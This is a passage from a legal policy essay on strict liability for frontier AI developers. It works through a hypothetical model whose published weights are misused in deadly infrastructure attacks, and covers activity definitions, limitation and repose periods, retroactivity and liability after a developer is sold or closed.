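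Court decisions give D some support. Shavell reports that courts have found operating a dam, displaying fireworks and transporting hazardous substances to be common activities, although very few people run dams. Courts have split on whether spraying pesticides is common. But in the acrylonitrile case, when Cyanamid argued that such shipments took place almost every day, the trial judge answered that the number of people taking part was what mattered, and that very few did.

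If the test counted users, D would face strict liability while it tested M privately or offered it to a few selected organisations, but could escape it by selling M to the whole town. This strange result is open to Shavell's main argument against the common usage requirement, which is that if strict liability is a good rule for one person who endangers the neighbours, it should be a good rule for each of a hundred people who do the same thing.

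A court applying the requirement should count the people who carry on the activity. The drafters justify the exemption for common activities partly by saying that drivers, for example, impose similar risks on one another. The residents of a town with poisoned water imposed no such risk on D. Weil makes a related point in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), describing the problem as harm to third parties who are not part of any transaction with the developer. Some residents may use M every day, but that doesn't justify treating the others as users.

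By this count, training, hosting and publishing frontier models would probably remain uncommon for years. A claim against someone who only runs a downloaded model could still fail, because thousands of people can do that.

The drafters also say that concern about an activity tends to ease once the activity "has moved beyond its initial stages" and become normal. That is reasonable for cars, which spread over decades while people learned what made them dangerous. By Clark's estimate, a hacking ability can go from a model on one company's servers to a model anyone can download for free within a year and a half, which leaves little time to find out how dangerous it is.

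### What "by all actors" excludes

Under the Third Restatement's test, a court judges how dangerous an activity is by the risk that remains when "all actors" take reasonable care. Someone who uses M to attack a water utility is not taking reasonable care, so a court that reads "all actors" literally must ignore deliberate misuse when it assesses the danger of releasing M.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that, even if D takes every reasonable precaution, releasing M will cause an average of 100 deaths a year:

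- 80 in attacks by criminals;
- 15 because customers carelessly give M too much control over their systems;
- 5 because M does something harmful that no reasonable precaution by anyone would have prevented.

The remaining risk is 100 deaths a year if the court assumes only that D is careful, but 5 if it assumes that everyone is. Five deaths a year might still count as a highly significant risk, but the families could no longer use the other 95 as evidence of it.

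The families could argue that this reading defeats the purpose of the test. Posner describes the Second Restatement's factors as a way to find the accidents "that negligence liability cannot adequately control." A court can reasonably assume that customers and utilities take care, because the threat of a negligence suit can persuade them to, but that threat would not deter someone who is prepared to kill 120 people. On this view, a court should assume reasonable care from everyone except criminals. The test in the first Restatement, part of which Justia reproduces, was whether "the utmost care" could eliminate the risk, and it did not specify whose care.

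This is the more sensible reading, but D has the better argument from the text. The drafters of the Third Restatement attribute the danger of guns to their improper use. In the 2005 draft, they justify strict liability for blasting partly by saying that it causes harm "essentially on its own". Simons thinks this is a poor justification because every accident also depends on the victim being there. He adds that a driver who has a heart attack and hits a pedestrian is, in the everyday sense, the only cause of the injury, yet isn't strictly liable. His criticism may persuade a court to give the drafters' reasoning less weight, but the test would still include the words "all actors".

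But when harm results from M's own behaviour, a court has no reason to assume that M behaves reasonably, because M is not a person with a legal duty to take care. If courts made that assumption, no AI model could be abnormally dangerous. The question is then whether reasonable care by the people involved would have prevented the behaviour. Weil thinks current science offers no way to prevent some of these failures.

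At common law, the internal test is the strongest of the five hypothetical cases for strict liability. Only D and the hospital could have taken precautions, and much of the risk may remain even if D followed the best available practice. The logistics agent is a weaker case because O could have removed most of the danger with a read-only temperature log. The other three cases involve a criminal, and the families would probably lose them on the literal reading.

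The phrase also rests on the assumption that whoever was careless will be held liable for negligence. In the acrylonitrile case, Posner was confident that somebody had been careless. But Sykes reports that when the case went back to the trial court, the judge refused to rule for the railroad on negligence without a trial, because Cyanamid had produced evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have caused the leak. Sykes points out that a victim may recover nothing if several companies handled the thing that caused the harm and nobody can tell which of them was careless. Families who sued D, a modifier and a hosting company could easily face this problem.

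A legislature can avoid these problems by changing a few words. It could ask whether a significant risk remains "even when the developer exercises reasonable care" and state that the risk includes foreseeable crimes by others.

### Publication as an activity or a lack of care

D could have kept M behind an API instead of publishing its weights. Whether that option counts against strict liability depends on how the activity is defined. If the activity is developing frontier models, hosting M is a precaution that D failed to take. D can then argue that reasonable care would have removed much of the risk, so the families should have to prove negligence. If the activity is publishing weights, hosting is a different activity rather than a more careful way of publishing, so D cannot rely on it to show that publication can be made safe.

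Posner distinguishes between being more careful and changing the activity. His example is a builder who uses a wrecking ball instead of dynamite. He argues that strict liability is useful because it encourages that kind of change. D's choice between hosting a model and publishing it fits this example well, since its customers get many of the same benefits either way.

Sykes would reply that the distinction is smaller than it looks, because a court in a negligence case can ask whether the defendant should have done something else entirely. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a court would ask that about the decision to build M at all. A jury could probably judge the choice between hosting and publishing more easily, because it can compare two ways of releasing the same model.

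The families should therefore claim in both negligence and strict liability. If D answers the negligence claim by arguing that publication was reasonable, it weakens its defence to the strict liability claim, because a jury that agrees will have found that M's weights reached the criminal even though D took reasonable care.

### Defining the activity by what the model can do

The description "publishing a dangerously capable model" is the most likely to capture the danger of M, but it is also the easiest to attack. A critic can say that this activity is abnormally dangerous only because its definition includes the word "dangerously", so a court using that definition would be assuming what it is supposed to decide.

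Ramakrishnan develops a more careful version of this objection. He considers limiting strict liability to harm that results from abnormally dangerous capabilities. The ability to send email very efficiently would not count, but the ability to design new pathogens would. He then asks a court to classify three hacking abilities:

- carrying out a long attack on critical infrastructure with little human help, which could kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars of damage;
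- finding vulnerabilities in sophisticated code;
- finding vulnerabilities in unsophisticated code.

Ramakrishnan sees no deep conceptual difference between a model that finds flaws in simple code, one that finds flaws in difficult code, and one that can carry out an attack. Each is more likely to cause serious harm than the one before, so its developer needs to take more care and have a stronger justification before releasing it. He concludes that a court drawing lines between these models would be making the same judgments as in a negligence case, only less openly.

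This argument is partly right, but it conflates two judgments. Under the Third Restatement's test for strict liability, a court has to decide how much risk remains after reasonable care, but not whether the developer had a good enough reason to run that risk. A jury in a negligence case has to consider both.

Courts already define activities by how dangerous the circumstances make them. In *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969), contractors digging a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite and wrecked a garage 125 feet away. New York's highest court held them liable without proof of negligence because an explosion in a built-up area was likely to cause damage. The same charge in an empty desert would endanger almost nobody, and a court could treat it differently without asking whether the tunnel was worth building. The court in *Spano* said the question was "who should bear the cost of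 any resulting damage," not whether the blasting was proper. Even Posner, who wanted the activity defined narrowly, described it as moving acrylonitrile by rail "through populated areas", and so included the circumstance that makes it dangerous.

The comparison is limited because M's capabilities are harder to establish than a blasting site's location. Anyone can see whether a site is in Brooklyn or the desert, and the blaster knows this before setting off the charge. Experts may disagree about what M can do, its developer may not know in advance, and extra software can turn a model that finds flaws into one that exploits them.

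The law on animals is a closer parallel because it often depends on what the owner knows. At common law, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite only if he knows, or has reason to know, that this particular dog is abnormally dangerous. Simons notes that half of all jurisdictions have dropped that condition by statute. The victim does not have to show that keeping the dog was unreasonable. A developer whose tests show that M can attack a water utility is in much the same position as an owner who knows that his dog bites. If the rule also covered what the developer "has reason to know", developers would gain less by not testing.

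D can also draw an argument from this body of law. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), also reprinted by Open Casebook, a friend's ram knocked down and repeatedly butted a farmer in Washington State. The farmer refused to accuse his friend of carelessness and instead asked the court to make all ram owners strictly liable, because rams are more dangerous than other sheep. The court declined, reasoning that a ram's temper is normal for its kind and tied to its usefulness for breeding, and that negligence law already requires more care with a ram than with a ewe. D would argue that M's hacking skill is just as inseparable from its usefulness to security engineers.

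That argument is strongest for the ability to find flaws in code, which defenders need every day. It is weaker for the ability to carry out a whole attack on critical infrastructure without help, although some defenders would use that to test their own systems. Ramakrishnan expects such models to become so widespread that publishing another one may help defenders more than attackers. If so, a developer would have a good defence to a negligence claim, but that would not mean the people killed in the remaining attacks should bear the loss. The New York court made the same point about blasting.

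A legislature should name the capability and the test for it, such as completing an attack on a simulated water utility without human help. D could then find out before release whether the rule applied to M. A court can't write a technical standard, but it can decide one case without classifying every hacking ability. Posner left open whether a company that ships bombs by rail should be strictly liable, because his case involved a rail car of acrylonitrile. A judge hearing the water utility case could likewise decide only whether it is abnormally dangerous to release a model that can carry out such an attack unaided, without ruling on models that merely find flaws in code.

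## When the activity ends and how long victims have to sue

Families who could prove every part of their case against D would still lose if they sued too late. Two kinds of time limit apply. A limitation period is the time a victim has to sue, usually counted from the injury. Under the discovery rule, which most states have adopted in some form, it starts only when the victim knew or should have known of the injury. A repose period is a final cut-off counted from the defendant's act, so it can expire before any harm occurs. Downey Brand's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds State Law Claims Cut Offs for Contamination Damages* explains that in California, certain claims over hidden building defects expire ten years after construction ends, even if the defect does no damage until year eleven.

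In 1987, CTS sold a contaminated site in North Carolina. Later owners learned of the contamination in 2009. North Carolina's repose period ended ten years after the defendant's last culpable act, so the owners' claims had expired about twelve years earlier. Federal environmental law overrides some state limitation periods, but the US Supreme Court decided in 2014 that it does not override repose periods, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*. North Carolina has since exempted groundwater contamination from its repose period (Barclay, 2015).

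### Finished acts and continuing ones

A repose period makes the choice of covered activity very important, because some activities end much sooner than others. Suppose a state allows suits for ten years after the defendant's last act. D finished training M in January 2027 and is still selling access to it in 2038. If the covered activity is training, D has been safe from strict liability since January 2037, although M still runs on its computers every day. If the activity is hosting, the ten years have not begun, because D is still hosting M. Storage continues until D deletes its last copy, and running an agent continues until the deployer switches it off.

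D publishes M on one day but may leave the download page up for years. The families could then argue that each download is a new publication that restarts their time to sue. In libel cases, courts generally reject that argument for websites and count the time from when an article first appears. A statute on model weights should state whether the time runs from first publication or from each download.

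If a thief copies M in 2028 and uses it in an attack in 2039, D may have kept storing its own copy throughout, but the storage that led to the attack ended with the theft. The ten-year period would run out in 2038, before the attack, so D would escape strict liability for it.

### Buried waste and published weights

Courts have disagreed for decades, mostly in pollution cases, about how long after an act ends its victims can still sue. From the 1940s until 1994, the US government disposed of toxic chemicals at an air force base in Denver. Robert Hoery bought a house seven blocks away in 1993, and in 1997 government tests found one of the chemicals in his well. He sued in 1998. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that Hoery should have known of the danger by 1995 and had therefore missed the two-year deadline to sue.

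A federal appeals court then asked the Colorado Supreme Court about state law. In *Hoery v. United States* (2003), the majority held that the wrong was still going on because the government's failure to remove the chemicals was itself wrongful, so each day they remained under Hoery's land was a new wrong. In Colorado's federal district court, landowners in *Cook v. Rockwell Intern. Corp* (2004) made the same argument about plutonium, which stays radioactive for tens of thousands of years.

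The Louisiana Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Marin v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2010). Exxon had put oilfield waste in unlined pits on farmland and closed the last of them by 1991. The owners knew by then that sugar cane would not grow there, but they did not sue until 2003. The court held that their tort claims were too late, because Exxon had stopped storing waste when the pits closed, and any waste still spreading was only an effect of that storage. The court also held that Exxon's failure to clean up did not extend the deadline, because every wrongdoer has a duty to put things right, and lawsuits exist to enforce that duty. One group of owners kept about $21 million in compensation, but only because Exxon still held leases that obliged it to repair the land.

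Under the doctrine of continuing torts, continuing acts usually extend the time to sue, but continuing effects of a finished act do not. The two can be hard to tell apart. Justice Knoll, dissenting in part in *Marin*, pointed out that waste was still seeping from the pits. The Colorado court cited several decisions from elsewhere that supported its approach. Montana's supreme court took a middle position in a 2012 case against a railway, holding that contamination that is still moving extends the time to sue only while somebody could reasonably clean it up (MGKF Litigation Blog, 2012).

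Published weights resemble Exxon's waste. D posts M on one day, and copies then spread without its help, so a court in Louisiana would probably say that D's act ended on the day of release. Montana's test gives the same result, because nobody can recall the copies and the harm can't be cleaned up, even at the start. Even in Colorado, D could argue that an open model fits the court's exception for irrigation ditches and railway lines, which are useful, lawful and meant to be permanent. The families have a good answer, because someone who lives beside a leaking ditch can sue at once for all the future damage, but nobody knows in 2027 whom M will hurt in 2032.

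These cases matter less for the limitation period. The families can't sue before the attack, so the period starts then, whether or not D's conduct was continuing. The doctrine could help them mainly where a repose period counts from D's last act, but they would have to persuade a court to extend the doctrine beyond trespass and nuisance, where these cases applied it.

### The time limits in four sets of rules

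Under the ARCH Act, victims have six years to sue from the date they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. The Act does not mention discovery of the cause. The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) allows four years from the date they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, and has no repose period.

The AI LEAD Act's shorter period could give victims more time to sue because it starts when the cause is discovered. Suppose a hospital network fails in 2032 and everyone blames an ordinary software fault. In 2039, D searches its old records and finds that M was responsible. The ARCH Act's six years would have ended in 2038, but the AI LEAD Act would let the families sue until 2043. The Future of Life Institute should add discovery of the cause to its bill, especially because developers have already found break-ins by searching old logs.

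State product liability law often combines a short limitation period with a repose period. JD Supra's *The Supreme Court’s CTS Decision Will Have Limited Impact On Environmental Litigation* describes repose periods as common for defective products and buildings. For products, the repose period typically runs ten years from the first sale, though some states allow longer and others have no repose period.

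The EU's Product Liability Directive gives victims three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company they can hold liable. Their right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, unless they have already sued. If the victim could not sue within ten years because the injury was slow to appear, the limit is 25 years.

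A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period when the modified product becomes available, but an ordinary update does not. Software updates and changes from an AI system's continuous learning can both count as substantial modifications. A developer that greatly improves its hosted model may therefore start a new period. If it only fixes small faults, the original date still applies, and on a literal reading of the directive, claims could expire while the developer is still running the model.

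### An attack in April 2032

Suppose D publishes M's weights on 1 March 2027. Someone modifies the model in 2030, and a criminal uses the modified version on 1 April 2032 in an attack that kills 120 people. Investigators trace the model to D on 1 June 2034. The table assumes that each law applies to M and that the state allows two years to sue.

| Rule | Last day to sue D | Result |
|---|---|---|
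| ARCH Act, open-weight clause | None, because the harm had to occur by 1 March 2032 | No claim; the attack came a month too late |
| ARCH Act, general rule | 1 April 2038 | In time, if a court lets the families use this rule |
| AI LEAD Act | 1 June 2038 | In time, but they must prove a defect, carelessness or a broken warranty |
| State product law, if the discovery rule covers the source | 1 June 2036 | In time; a ten-year repose period would end on 1 March 2037 |
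| State product law, if the clock starts with the deaths | 1 April 2034 | Too late by two months when they learn of D |
| EU directive | 1 March 2037 | In time, but they must prove a defect |

Under the ARCH Act, the claim depends on whether the open-weight clause displaces the general rule, which is unsettled. If a court decided that it does, the families could sue only under other law, such as negligence.

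Even if the general rule applies, D could use the five-year delay to argue that its contribution was too remote. A jury could reject that argument because M still had the skills D taught it.

The 2030 modification does not restart D's five years. If E, another frontier developer, made and published the modified version that year, E has its own five-year period, which lasts until 2035. The families could then sue E under the open-weight clause without winning the argument about the general rule. If F made it at home, the families have no such alternative under the Act.

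In a state without a generous discovery rule, the time limit for suing may start at the deaths, because the families knew of them at once. In *Marin*, the Louisiana court accepted that the time limit may not start until a victim learns who or what caused the damage, but it expected victims to investigate diligently. Families who waited for the police to identify the model would probably meet that standard, but it would be harder for families who had ignored early reports naming M.

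The EU's three-year period would last until 1 June 2037, but the ten-year limit ends three months earlier. Discovering the cause late does not extend that limit to 25 years, because the longer period covers only injuries that are slow to appear. If the modification was substantial and the modifier supplied its version commercially, the modifier can face claims until 2040. The families could try to hold D to the later date too. Under the directive, a modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and a licence that invites people to alter M looks like consent. D would reply that it consented to modification in general, not to this particular one.

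The six-year record-keeping period in the Future of Life Institute's product bill would also be too short in this case. D could destroy its safety records in March 2033, fifteen months before the families learned whom to sue.

### Models older than the law

M may also be older than the statute. The ARCH Act takes effect 90 days after a state enacts it, but does not specify whether it covers models trained or released earlier. American courts generally presume that a new statute does not attach new liability to past conduct unless the legislature clearly intended it to. If a state enacted the Act in 2029, D would argue that it had trained and published M two years before, and the families would argue that liability attaches to the harm, which came in 2032.

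The institute's product bill avoids this dispute by covering harm that occurs after the bill takes effect, regardless of when the developer made or released the model. The AI LEAD Act covers any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened before then. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this may be unfair and may violate due process. Congress has imposed liability for past conduct before. For example, the federal hazardous-waste law makes companies pay to clean up waste they dumped before the law existed.

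In the EU, the date a product reaches the market determines which liability rules apply. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the cutoff by a day, so the new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. A model that reached the EU market on 1 December, as Amazon's Ergo may have done, would come under the new rules only after a substantial modification.

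A legislature can apply strict liability to the hosting and storage of old models without much unfairness. D has 90 days to decide whether M is worth the risk, and if it isn't, D can switch M off and delete the weights. But D can do nothing about weights it published in 2027. Strict liability could compensate people harmed by those copies but could not change D's decision to release them. It should therefore cover only later releases, and negligence law should continue to govern the old ones.

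### Developers that have been sold or closed

A company that merges with D normally takes on its liabilities. In *Marin*, for example, the owners sued Exxon partly over the operations of its predecessor, Humble Oil. A company that buys only D's assets usually does not take on its liabilities, unless it agrees to take them on or is really the same business under a new name.

The ARCH Act makes this problem worse because its definition of a frontier developer requires both a past training run and present control of a model. Suppose D sells all its models to B in 2031 and stops working on AI. D carried out the training run but no longer controls a model, while B controls M but has never trained a large model. Under a literal reading, neither company is a frontier developer when M kills 120 people in 2032. A court might avoid this result by looking at D's position when it trained M. The drafters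 should remove the doubt by covering anyone who has ever developed or controlled the model that caused the harm, and by making B liable alongside D.

If D has closed, there may be nobody to sue. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, generally allows lawsuits against a dissolved company for three years. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer can be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or otherwise out of reach. That would help the victims of O's warehouse agent, but not the victims of a criminal who ran M himself. The EU directive lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, for victims when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. A state that adopts strict liability should require a developer, before it dissolves or sells its models, to buy insurance against later claims.

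### How long liability should last

The European Parliament and Council justify the ten-year limit by saying that products age and safety standards rise. Weights don't wear out, but M will look primitive beside the models of 2037. The EU's Court of Justice gave another reason for the old directive's ten-year limit in a case about a progressive disease. Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive* reports that the court wanted to limit the burden of strict liability so that it would not hold back new technology. The court also observed that victims can stop the ten-year period from running by starting proceedings. Someone who is already ill may be able to do that, but the future victims of an attack cannot.

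Insurers also want a date after which they face no more claims. A cut-off helps them only by denying claims to later victims, so its value to them depends on how quickly an old model stops being dangerous. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent in the first year after M's release and halves every year as defences improve and criminals move to newer models. About 97 percent of the total risk then falls within five years, so a five-year cut-off saves the insurer almost nothing. If the risk instead stays at 0.1 percent a year for twenty years, the same cut-off removes three quarters of the insurer's risk, but victims of a catastrophe after year five have no claim.

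Lost evidence is a stronger reason for a time limit in negligence cases than in strict liability cases, because negligence cases rely on witnesses to remember what precautions the defendant took. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to decide whether those precautions were adequate, and experts can still run an exact copy of the model many years later.

If a legislature wants a cut-off, ten years would be better than five, with a longer period for slow injuries such as those from a drug that a model designed. The period should start when outsiders first get access to the model, whether D hosts it or publishes it, so that D can't shorten its liability by publishing. D would escape strict liability for a model it was still selling after the ten years, but developers usually replace their models long before then.

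SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in the North Carolina case, objected that repose gives polluters "an incentive to conceal the hazards they have created" until the period ends. Her objection is stronger for AI developers, because thieves can copy weights without removing them and a victim may never notice a break-in. The period should not run while a developer is hiding a theft or a break-in.
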